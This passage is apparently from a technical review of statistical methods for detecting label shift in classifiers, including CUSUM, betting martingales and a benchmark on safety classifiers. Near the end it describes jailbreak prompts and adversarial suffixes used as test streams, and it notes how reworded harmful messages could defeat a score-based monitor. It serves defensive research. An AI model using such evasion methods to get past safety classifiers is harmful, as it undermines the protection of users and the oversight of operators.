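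Lipton and colleagues instead solve for each class's weight, the ratio of its new proportion to its old one. In the example, the weights are 2 for harmful messages and 0.89 for harmless ones. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published a similar correction for screening tests in 1966. Researchers in quantification, the field that estimates class proportions, call this method adjusted counting, and *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) cites a proof that it is unbiased under class shift. Lipton and colleagues added error bounds and showed that, under their conditions, the true mix has changed if and only if the predicted mix has, which justifies testing predicted classes.

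Those conditions are that p(x|y) has not changed, that the labelled data contain every class that appears in the window, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The first is the hardest to guarantee. In the earlier example where scams alone became more common, the true base rate was 20%, but the filter caught only 80% of harmful messages and the flag rate was 20%. BBSE would estimate the base rate as (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 17.6%, and a bigger window would not correct the error. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that once the relation between the old data and the new no longer holds, even unlimited unlabelled inputs cannot determine how scores are distributed within each true class.

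Lipton and colleagues offer a partial check. The operator reweights the labelled data to the estimated mix and compares the result with the window using a kernel, as in MMD. If class shift describes the change well, the remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error.

### Why a poor classifier inflates the error

The poor filter from the first section flags 60% of harmful and 40% of harmless messages. At a base rate of 20%, it flags 44% of all messages, and BBSE recovers the base rate as (0.44 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20. But dividing by 0.60 − 0.40 multiplies any error in the numerator by five. With 1,000 messages, the standard error of the estimate is 7.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 35%. If the filter flagged harmful and harmless messages at the same rate, the calculation would divide by zero and the matrix would be singular, meaning that it has no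 inverse.

With more than two classes, the confusion matrix can be nearly singular even if the classifier is accurate on most of them. If a classifier can hardly tell threats from scams, BBSE may estimate their combined share well but the split between them poorly.

The error bound of Lipton and colleagues makes this precise. For k classes, n labelled examples and a window of m inputs, the squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

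(1 / σ²) × (‖w‖² × log n / n + k × log m / m),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of true weights and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, written as shares of all inputs. A singular matrix has σ = 0. The message filter has a σ of 0.089 and the poor filter 0.028, which makes the bound about ten times as large. Even a perfect classifier has a σ no larger than the share of its rarest class, here 0.10, and this is one reason why Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers of labelled examples from each class. The bound is useful mainly for its shape. With the constants in the proof, it would not apply to the message filter until the operator had about 117,000 labelled messages.

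A larger window does not shrink the term with n, so it cannot correct a confusion matrix that the operator measured badly. Suppose the operator estimates a false positive rate of 6% from labelled data when the true rate is 5%. On a normal day, when the true base rate is 10%, BBSE then estimates 8.9%. When the true base rate is 1%, it estimates −0.2%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which prevents a negative estimate but does not correct the underlying error.

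For nearly singular matrices, they suggest using scores instead of predicted classes, merging classes that the classifier confuses, or using a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. Their procedure for correcting a classifier assumes no shift if σ falls below a preset value. A later method, Regularized Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS), adds a penalty term, which *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes as protection against singularity. According to *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), RLLS has outperformed BBSE in experiments, but researchers have mostly tested such methods on fairly small datasets and have rarely considered imbalanced training data. The data for a message filter with 10% harmful messages is imbalanced.

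### Expectation-maximisation and calibration

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a different estimator in 2002, which uses the scores and needs no confusion matrix. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimation when part of the data is hidden, here the true classes. EM alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every score to the current estimate of the mix, using the prior correction from the previous section.
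2. Average the corrected scores over the window, and take the averages as the new estimate of the mix.

Suppose the filter gives every flagged message a score of 0.667 and every passed message a score of 0.012, and these are the true shares of harmful messages in each group on an average day. In one window, the filter flags 22% of messages. EM starts from the base rate of 10%, and its first estimate is the average score in the window, 15.6%. Correcting the scores to that rate and averaging again gives 18.4%. The next round gives 19.5%, and the estimate settles at 20%, the same as BBSE's. The two methods agree here because two-valued scores contain no more information than the predicted classes. Real scores vary, so EM can also use the difference between a message scored 0.55 and one scored 0.99, which is lost when flags are only counted.

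EM finds the mix that makes the observed inputs most probable, as Sipka and colleagues explain. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this likelihood is concave in the mix, so EM cannot get stuck at a local peak lower than the global one.

EM needs calibrated scores, meaning that 60% of the messages that score 0.60 should truly be harmful. Suppose the filter is overconfident and gives flagged messages 0.80 instead of 0.667. On a normal day, with the true base rate at 10%, EM then settles at 12.6%, which falsely indicates a shift. Alexandari and colleagues found a simple partial remedy, which is to use the average score on labelled reference data (here 11.8%) as the old mix that EM compares with, instead of the true share of harmful labels (10%). On a normal day EM then also returns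 11.8%, which is still too high, but the ratio of new to old is 1, so it no longer indicates a shift.

A language model that classifies messages from instructions alone has no training examples, so there is no training mix to use as the old mix. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) argues that the old mix must instead be the model's implicit prior, the mix with which its scores are consistent.

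It is better to fix the scores first. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by one number, chosen on labelled data, which makes it more or less confident overall. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often left systematic errors in the class averages, and added a separate correction term for each class. They compared the estimators on simulated shifts, using the squared error of the weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the most extreme shifts and 8,000 images in each sample, the median errors were:

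| Method | Median squared error |
|---|---|
| EM, uncalibrated scores | 0.0080 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.0069 |
| BBSE using uncalibrated scores | 0.0009 |
| EM, temperature scaling with class corrections | 0.0002 |

Uncalibrated EM was nearly nine times worse than BBSE, and well-calibrated EM was about four times better than BBSE. The ordering was similar on most of the other data, but with 100 classes, mild shifts and the largest samples, RLLS did slightly better than EM even after the class corrections. Calibration also matters for other methods. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) found that shifting a classifier's scores by increasing amounts made several estimation methods less precise and less accurate, and their intervals contained the true value less often.

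The incremental method of Zhang, Batista and Kanhere first counts the classes of the confident predictions, then corrects the remaining inputs from most to least confident. Its advantage over EM depends on calibration. The method had lower errors with class corrections, but EM did better on handwritten digits in all nine settings with plain temperature scaling. Zhang et al. nonetheless claim a consistent advantage in their abstract.

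Their tables also show that plain counting, which takes the predicted mix at face value, can be the most accurate method when the shift is mild. For extreme shifts on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 labelled images, counting had an error of 0.050, compared with 0.003 for well-calibrated EM. For mild shifts with 1,000 labelled images, counting had the lowest error, 0.0014, compared with 0.0021 for the best alternative. On the digits, with 500 labelled images, the best alternative's error was nearly five times that of counting. Correcting a prediction adds noise from the confusion matrix or the calibration, and when the mix has barely changed there is little bias to remove. An operator with few labelled messages could reasonably use the raw flag rate to trigger the alarm and estimate the base rate only afterwards.

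It is less certain whether any of this applies to messages. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most quantification methods under class shift, but reports finding no earlier discussion of their use in monitoring online content.

### How many messages a test needs

Suppose the operator wants to detect a rise in the base rate with a one-sided test, a false alarm rate of 1% and a power of 90%. Let p₀ be the normal flag rate and p₁ the flag rate after the shift. The limit has to lie 2.33 standard deviations above p₀, because a normal distribution exceeds that point 1% of the time. For 90% power, p₁ must lie a further 1.28 of its own standard deviations above the limit. Both standard deviations shrink with the square root of the number of messages n, and solving for n gives

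n = [ (2.33 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

For a doubling of the base rate, p₀ is 0.135 and p₁ is 0.22, so n is about 244. The table gives other cases, including a test for a fall in the last row.

| Change in base rate | Message filter (90% and 5%) | Poor filter (60% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 244 | 7,960 |
| 10% to 15% | 914 | 31,800 |
| 10% to 12% | 5,450 | 198,000 |
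| 10% to 11% | 21,400 | 793,000 |
| 10% to 5% | 754 | 31,600 |

Halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the number of messages needed to detect it. At 10,000 messages a day, the message filter needs about 35 minutes of traffic to reveal a doubling and just over two days to reveal a rise to 11%. The poor filter would need 79 days to reveal the rise to 11%, and the attack may be over by then.

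Shifts in rare classes are harder to detect. If harmful messages normally make up 1% of the total, detecting a doubling to 2% takes about 10,400 messages. This is because a shift of one percentage point raises the flag rate only from 5.85% to 6.7%, and most flags are false.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the normal flag rate is known exactly and that messages are independent. If the rate is estimated from a reference sample of 300,000 messages, the 21,400 rises to about 23,000. If clumping doubles the standard deviation, every number in the table quadruples. The 1% false-alarm rate also applies to each window, so a service that tests 41 windows a day, each of 244 messages, will have a false alarm every two or three days. The next section covers this problem.

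### What experiments have found

Lipton and colleagues tested detection on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed some of the fives from the reference data, which made fives more common in the test data by comparison, and ran a KS test on the outputs of a small network. Without a shift, the false alarm rate matched the chosen level. With half the fives removed, the test had more power than a kernel test on the raw images, and its power increased with longer training. Better training also raised the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, as the theory would suggest.

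Rabanser and colleagues extended the comparison to ten kinds of simulated shift on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Most of the shifts altered the images, with noise, rotation or adversarial changes. The figures below are the shares of shifts that each test detected, averaged over all the kinds:

| Signal and test | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
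| Scores, KS | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Predicted classes, chi-squared | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Compressed images, MMD | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.61 | not run |

The compressed images came from an untrained network and were the best of the signals tested with MMD. The table favours scores over predicted classes, but its averages mostly reflect altered images, which often change the scores without changing the predicted class. For a pure class shift, the arithmetic above favours counting classes, at least when the classifier separates them well.

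Only one of the ten kinds of shift was a pure class shift, which removed 10%, 50% or all of the images of one class. It was among the hardest to detect. The KS test detected it in 7% of cases with 200 images, 33% with 500, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. MMD did worse, detecting it in 30% of cases with 1,000 images. This is partly because the samples were small. Removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, and even a test for that class alone, using a perfect classifier, would need about 11,000 images for 90% power. By contrast, the KS test detected a medium distortion of the images in 80% of cases with 500 images. An operator who reads that a tool detects "drift" in small windows should therefore ask which kind of drift its developers tested.

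Their test also detected an unexpected shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open. This difference did not harm the classifier. But even a reference sample that everyone accepts as normal can differ from new data for reasons unrelated to any attack, and a test with enough data will detect such differences.

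*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents a method for small windows and tests it on the larger ImageNet collection. The method uses reference data to compute ten confidence thresholds, each with a lower bound on the share of normal inputs that should exceed it. The monitor adds up how far the window falls short of these bounds and tests whether the total is above zero. With windows of 50 images and a standard network, the method's AUROC for telling shifted windows from normal ones was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for KS on scores. With 10 images, the AUROC was 0.78 for the method and 0.61 for KS. With 1,000 images, KS was practically perfect.

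Their method is also fast, because it stores only the thresholds and bounds. In a simulated run with a million reference images, it took less than a thousandth of a second per window, while their KS implementation took 95 seconds because it processes the whole reference sample again for each window. The chi-squared test doesn't need to reprocess the sample either, because it reduces the sample to one count per class.

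However, the method can miss a class shift because it responds to a drop in the network's confidence. If a flood consists of blatant threats that the filter recognises with high confidence, the share of confident predictions stays the same or rises, and no bound fails. None of the shifts that Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested was a pure change in the class mix, so their results provide little evidence about this case.

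Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared two open-source libraries for detecting shift, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others, using only classes that the collections share. Accuracy fell on the new collections, for example from 98% to 84% for the smallest network on one of them. They then tested the libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size but depended heavily on the test. The Cramér–von Mises test, which is related to KS but uses the gaps at all values instead of only the largest, had high detection rates at 16 images, whereas NannyML's test based on the Hellinger distance had low rates in small windows. The KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML.

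The experiments also included a third library, PyTorch-OOD, which scores each image separately. Its methods mostly took less than a millisecond per image, but their AUROC in the main comparison was only 0.71 to 0.77. At a threshold that caught 95% of the images from the new collection, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones. This is a good reason to use windows, because a difference that is hardly visible in one image can be clear in the average of 64.

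Windows that small would not suit the message filter, because with 64 messages and a false alarm rate of 1%, a test on the flag rate would detect a doubling of the base rate only about a third of the time. The shift that Almansour and Tonguz tested was easier to detect, since the new photographs differed in location and camera as well as in any class proportions. They acknowledge that their design does not isolate one kind of shift. They also score the window methods by the share of shifted windows that each detector reports. A detector that raises alarms too readily can score well on that measure alone, so the ranking is a weak basis for choosing a tool.

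### When a new class appears

All the estimates above divide the window among classes the classifier already knows. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) contrasts class shift with open-set label shift, in which a class absent from the training data appears. In the formal definition from *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025), p(x|y) stays fixed for the known classes, their proportions may change, and a new class makes up an unknown share of the inputs.

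Suppose a new kind of message makes up 10% of the traffic, and the filter, which has never seen one, flags 40% of them. The other 90% keep their usual mix and flag rate. The overall flag rate rises to 0.9 × 13.5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 16.2%, and BBSE estimates a base rate of 13.1%. The alarm is justified, but the estimate treats the rise as a change in the mix of known classes, because BBSE's equation has no term for the new one. If the filter happened to flag 13.5% of the new messages, the overall flag rate would not change. EM cannot account for a new class either. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* points out that no prior correction can recover a class to which the classifier gives a probability of zero.

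To estimate the share of a new class, a method needs further assumptions about how members of that class differ from those of the known classes. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) considers the case where the known classes also change, both in their proportions and in what their members look like. The conditions that earlier work relied on under label shift are not enough to identify the new class in this case. A spammer creates it by introducing a new kind of message while rewording the old ones.

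## Detecting a shift as inputs arrive

A batch test controls the probability of a false alarm in a single window, but a monitor repeats the test on every new window, so the probability of at least one false alarm grows. With a 1% false alarm rate and one window a day, that probability reaches 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰) after 30 days and 97% after a year.

An operator can make each test stricter. To keep the probability of at least one false alarm in a year below 5%, a daily test needs a false alarm rate of 0.05 / 365, or about 0.014%. For a one-sided test on the message filter's flag rate, this moves the limit from 2.33 to 3.64 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of detecting a rise in the base rate from 10% to 11% on any one day then falls from 56% to 13%.

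Testing each window separately also ignores evidence from earlier windows. Five days in a row with flag counts just below the limit would be very unlikely by chance, but a monitor that tests each day alone raises no alarm. Even a huge shift goes undetected until the window ends. Sequential methods avoid both problems by updating a score after every input, and they control false alarms over the whole stream.

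### False alarms in a simulated month

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted the alarms that five common detectors raised in 30 simulated days of monitoring. The data were about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the same data as the reference sample, so every alarm was false. Each run was repeated five times.

The worst detector was the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in industry. It sorts a feature's values into bins and computes

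PSI = sum over bins of (a − e) × log(a / e),

where a is the bin's share of the current batch and e its share of the reference sample. By convention, a PSI above 0.2 is an alarm. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30.

| Inputs per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

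The PSI raised alarms almost constantly at 50 and 100 inputs, but on fewer than half the days at 150. Singh describes its alarms as near-constant below about 200 inputs, which is not true at 150.

The problem is the fixed threshold, which is too strict for small batches and too lenient for large ones. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9 / n for a batch of n inputs. At 50 inputs the average is 0.18, so a monitor that checks 14 features will nearly always find at least one above 0.2. When the message filter's base rate doubles, the PSI of its flag rate is only 0.05, and it does not reach 0.2 until the base rate is about 32%, regardless of how many messages are in the window.

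The study is weaker evidence on other points. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it, and the paper gives 0.05 / 14 as roughly 0.007 instead of 0.0036. The simulated shifts changed only the person's age, not the class mix. The MMD test raised almost no false alarms but also missed every shift, even a 20-year change in age, so a low false-alarm rate alone does not show that a test works well.

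### The CUSUM algorithm

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. For the message filter, the operator chooses q₀, the normal flag rate, and q₁, the flag rate after a shift worth detecting. A score S starts at zero, and for each message the monitor does the following:

1. Add log(q₁ / q₀) to S if the filter flags the message, and log((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)) if it passes it.
2. If S is now below zero, set it to zero.
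3. If S has reached a threshold h, raise an alarm.

Each step is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability after the shift divided by its normal probability. For a doubling of the base rate, q₀ is 0.135 and q₁ is 0.22, so a flagged message adds 0.488 to the score and a passed one subtracts 0.103. Before the shift, the score falls by an average of 0.024 per message, ignoring resets. After the shift, it rises by an average of 0.027 per message towards the threshold.

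Without the reset, the score would fall by about 235 over a normal day of 10,000 messages. A shift the next morning would have to reverse that whole drop before it could cause an alarm.

Statisticians in industrial process control developed this yes/no version, the Bernoulli CUSUM. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), its first major use in the field was to check whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level.

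Mejia and Gornet, in *Detecting shifts in your data*, describe a simpler running score that grows with the difference between the expected and observed mix of predicted classes. They tested it on handwritten digits after removing some of the zeros, and it could detect the change within 1,000 images, though they call it "far from the state of the art". The shift was present from the first image, so the test does not show how the score would react to a shift after a long normal period.

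### Run length and delay

A CUSUM has no windows, so the usual measure of its false alarms is the average run length, which is the average number of inputs before an alarm when nothing has changed. A threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least e^h, as the betting argument below explains. With h = ln 10,000, or about 9.21, the average is at least 10,000 messages.

The delay depends on how fast the score rises after a shift. The average rise per message is the KL divergence of the new flag rate from the normal one, the same measure used earlier for class mixes. Here it is 0.0268, so to a first approximation the score takes about 344 messages (9.21 / 0.0268) to reach the threshold.

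Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do much better. If the average run length is at least γ, the worst-case average delay cannot be shorter than about log γ / KL when γ is large, and CUSUM achieves this. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reviews this work. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the limit arises because each input after the change supplies KL units of evidence on average, and the limit on false alarms requires log γ units before an alarm. That paper is about detecting where made-up claims begin in a language model's text. Its 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word) together supply an estimated 3.5 units, so in theory 1.3 tokens are enough for an average run length of 100. One message's flag supplies about 1/130 as much evidence as one token's measurements.

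*Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, explains that the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about 86 messages to the message filter's delay. Small shifts take much longer to detect. With q₁ set for each shift and the same threshold, the first-order delay is about 1,290 messages for a rise in the base rate to 15% and 30,300 for a rise to 11%. The poor filter from the first section, which flags 60% of harmful and 40% of harmless messages, would need about 11,300 messages to detect a doubling of the base rate.

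The guarantee of e^h greatly understates the average run length. At h = 9.21, a standard approximation for yes/no data puts the message filter's average at about 500,000 messages, or 50 days. Lowering the threshold to about 5.3 gives an average of 10,000 messages and cuts the delay to about 170. Operators can instead find a suitable threshold by simulation. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a program that does this for hospitals, for example by limiting the probability of a false alarm to 5% over a year with one operation a day.

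The batch test for a doubling, with windows of 244 messages and a false alarm rate of 1% per window, raises a false alarm every 24,400 messages on average. If the shift starts at a random point in a window, the test detects it after about 280 messages on average. A CUSUM with the same average run length takes about 200. The gap is wider when the shift is larger than expected. If the base rate jumps to 40%, the same CUSUM takes about 50 messages and the batch test about 170.

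A CUSUM can be slow to detect shifts smaller than expected. With q₁ at 22%, the score tends to rise only if the flag rate exceeds 17.5%, which corresponds to a base rate of 14.7%. If the base rate rises to 12%, the score still tends to fall, and an alarm at h = 9.21 takes about 23,000 messages. It would take about 4,500 with q₁ set for a base rate of 12% and the same average run length. An operator can run several CUSUMs side by side, including one with q₁ below q₀ to detect falls in the flag rate. Lorden also analysed a version that estimates the new value from the data, and showed that it still achieves the best first-order delay. Later versions by Lorden and Pollak are easier to compute.

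After an alarm, most CUSUMs reset their score to zero, so a shift that continues causes a series of separate alarms. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) proposes keeping the score running and treating the alarm as active until the score falls below the threshold. The score needs a ceiling, or it climbs so high during a long shift that the alarm continues well after the shift ends. In the paper's example, the alarm lasted from input 33 to input 66 with a ceiling and to input 86 without one.

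All these figures assume that messages are independent, and a CUSUM is more sensitive to clumps than a daily count is. At h = 9.21, 19 flagged messages in a row raise an alarm even if the CUSUM starts at zero. One sender could cause that by posting 19 near-copies of a threat, while adding 19 flags to a normal day's 1,350 would hardly affect a batch test.

### From flags to scores

Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, showed how a CUSUM can use a classifier's scores instead of its flags. In general, a CUSUM on the inputs themselves needs the likelihood ratio of each whole input, which is hard to estimate for a text or an image. In a class shift from base rate b to b′, that ratio depends only on s, the probability that the input belongs to the class of interest at the old base rate:

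likelihood ratio = (b′ / b − (1 − b′) / (1 − b)) × s + (1 − b′) / (1 − b).

A calibrated classifier's score estimates s, so the monitor needs no further model. If the base rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the ratio is 1.11 × s + 0.89. A message that scores 0.99 adds 0.69 to the CUSUM, one that scores 0.60 adds 0.44, and one that scores 0.01 subtracts 0.11. Any score above the old base rate of 0.10 is evidence for the shift. If every flagged message scored 0.667 and every passed message 0.012, as in an earlier example, the formula would give the same steps as counting flags.

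A monitor should not put the filter's yes/no predictions into this formula as if they were probabilities. A flag would then add 0.69 and a pass would subtract 0.12, which is right only for a filter that makes no mistakes. The monitor's score would tend to rise at any flag rate above 14.5%, barely more than the normal 13.5%, and at h = 9.21 the monitor would raise a false alarm every two or three thousand messages. Evans and G'Sell prove that with yes/no predictions the method approaches the best possible one only as both error rates go to zero. With probability scores, it does so as long as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones.

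They tested the method on simulated data in which each input was a pair of numbers and the base rate rose from 40% to 70%. Every method had an average run length of 500. When the classifier's assumptions held, the score-based CUSUM had an average delay of 28.8 inputs, about the same as the 29.0 of a CUSUM that knew the true likelihood ratio. Repeated Cramér–von Mises tests on the classifier's scores took 46.9 inputs with 200 training examples and 32.6 with 5,000. A nearest-neighbour method, which makes no assumption about the kind of shift, took at least 155. When the data badly violated the classifier's assumptions, the score-based CUSUM's delay rose to 41.9, compared with 33.4 for the CUSUM that knew the true ratio. It was still faster than the other practical methods.

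The method is much less reliable if p(x|y) also changes. In further simulations, the base rate rose as before, but the two classes also moved closer together or past each other. The delay was 70 inputs after a small move and 541 after the largest. Since the average run length was 500, the monitor took longer to raise an alarm after the largest move than when nothing had changed. For that move, the repeated tests took 177 inputs and the ideal CUSUM took 28.9. An attacker who floods the message filter with reworded harmful messages could have a similar effect, because the messages' lower scores would offset the increase in their number.

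Evans and G'Sell also simulated a dengue outbreak, using records of 5,720 children with fever in three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had the disease. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the children and resampled the rest so that the share with dengue rose to 68%. A CUSUM on the classifier's scores needed about 26 patients to detect the rise, compared with about 12 for a CUSUM that used the true diagnoses. The score-based CUSUM did equally well when it averaged the likelihood ratio over new shares between 60% and 80% instead of assuming 68%. An operator therefore needs only a rough idea of the new base rate, though this range was narrow and included the right answer. The patient data are real, but the outbreak was created by resampling, which keeps the symptoms within each class the same.

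### Betting against normal traffic

A CUSUM can limit how often false alarms occur on average, but on an endless stream it will eventually raise one. A betting test can limit the probability of ever raising one. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each message before the filter classifies it, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. For example, each flagged message could multiply the bettor's wealth by 0.22 / 0.135, or 1.63, and each passed message could multiply it by 0.78 / 0.865, or 0.90. At the normal flag rate of 0.135, the average factor is 0.22 + 0.78 = 1, so the bettor expects no profit. To limit the probability of a false alarm to α, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 1%.

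If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is at most α. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100. Every bet is fair, so the expected wealth can never exceed 1, whatever the stopping rule. If the probability of reaching 100 were more than 1%, the expected wealth would be more than 1. This result, Ville's inequality (1939), lets an operator check for an alarm after every message, for as long as the service runs, without correcting for repeated tests.

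The drawback is a long delay in detecting late shifts. The logarithm of this bettor's wealth changes by the same steps as the CUSUM but never resets, so it falls by about 235 on a normal day. The alarm would come about 170 messages after the base rate doubled if that happened at the start of the stream, but about 9,000 messages after if it happened a day later. A bettor who stakes less after losses would recover sooner.

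The CUSUM's reset amounts to restoring the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This removes the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but there is still a lower limit on the average run length, the average number of normal messages before a false alarm. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a new bettor with a wealth of 1 joins at every message, and the monitor raises an alarm when the bettors' total wealth reaches a threshold, say 10,000. The total grows by an average of 1 per normal message, so the average run length is at least 10,000 messages. A CUSUM in effect follows only the richest bettor, whose wealth cannot exceed the total, so with the same threshold its average run length is also at least 10,000 messages.

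The guarantee requires the bettor to choose each bet before seeing the outcome. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, had to correct a program that broke this rule. The odds must also be fair given everything that has happened so far. A daily cycle or a clump of copies makes them unfair, because the bettor can then predict the next message better than the odds allow. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) relaxes a different requirement, that the full distribution of the scores be known. Its guarantee on the run length requires only that the scores are bounded and that their mean under normal conditions does not exceed a stated value, and its monitor still achieves the best first-order delay.

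Monitors usually estimate that normal mean from a reference sample, and errors in the estimate can raise the false alarm rate. In Leong's simulations on streams of 500 inputs, a betting test had a false alarm rate of 0% to 0.8% when it knew the mean and 1.0% to 4.5% when it estimated the mean from 500 scores. With 2,000 scores, the range was 0.2% to 2.2%. Longer streams should make the problem worse, since a test that adjusts its bets will eventually profit from any fixed error in the mean.

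### Conformal martingales and WATCH

A conformal test martingale compares each new input with reference data, so the operator does not need to know the normal mean. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current one, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. For each new input, the monitor computes a p-value, the share of all inputs so far that are at least as unusual as the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The martingale tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets against this pattern. One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.02 gives a factor of 1.48 and one of 0.90 gives a factor of 0.60.

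This requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. Any lasting change in the inputs, even a harmless one, breaks exchangeability. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If its patients become slightly younger, its predictions may even improve, but an ordinary conformal martingale will still raise an alarm.

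WATCH therefore weights each reference input by an estimate of how much more common such inputs have become. If the estimate is accurate and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, the weighted p-values are again spread evenly and the wealth does not grow. The main martingale should then raise an alarm only if that relation changes or if the inputs change too much for the weights to correct. A separate martingale, computed from the inputs alone, determines when weighting starts. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the separate one does not, WATCH attributes the alarm to a concept shift.

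Prinster and colleagues compared detection delays on three public datasets with simulated concept shifts. When the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, their method, WATCH, took 116 inputs to detect the shift on medical spending data, while an earlier betting method that tracks the model's errors took 537. The ratios were similar on the other two datasets. WATCH's advantage was much smaller when the average run length was set to 20,000. Its Shiryaev–Roberts version took 102 inputs against 111 on the medical data and 143 against 193 on another dataset, but was slightly slower on the third, at 156 against 154. The paper nonetheless describes this version as significantly faster.

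WATCH's main martingale needs the true label of every input, which the message filter's moderators cannot supply in time. The martingale that uses only the inputs avoids this problem, but it responds to a new topic as readily as to an increase in threats. WATCH's diagnosis distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift but has no category for class shift, in which both p(x) and p(y|x) change.

The theory requires a condition on how each input may depend on the order of earlier ones, which the first four versions of the paper omitted. The fifth version corrects this and includes a counterexample with three inputs. The condition holds in the experiments' setting, so Prinster and colleagues left the experimental results unchanged.

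### A benchmark on safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment tested a monitor on classifiers much like the message filter. It covered four safety classifiers, which judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. Two were small models that Leong had fine-tuned, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections:

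- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased
- prompts that mix languages
- harmful requests inside long harmless texts
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts that people wrote to get around a model's safeguards
- harmful prompts with a suffix that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier

With 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 prompts, this made 800 runs.

The monitor used the KS statistic to compare the scores in a sliding window with a fixed reference sample. Leong ran it on 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest KS value in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. A threshold set this way accounts for repeated testing, but only over streams of similar length.

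The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor raised none on a paired control stream without the shift, which Leong calls control-validated detection. In the other 106, the alarm came before the shift, the monitor also raised one on the control, or both. With windows of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, ranging from 23.5 for DeBERTa on real jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on mixed languages. False alarm rates on the controls ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates are not an independent check, because the prompts in the control streams also appeared in the streams used to set the threshold.

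Traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, and the wording changed at the same time, so the results do not show how the monitor would handle a pure class shift or a smaller shift, such as a rise in the base rate from 10% to 20%. With an average delay of about 40 prompts, the alarm typically came when shifted prompts filled about 40% of the window. The program also cut every text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long prompts, so that collection did not test what its name suggests.

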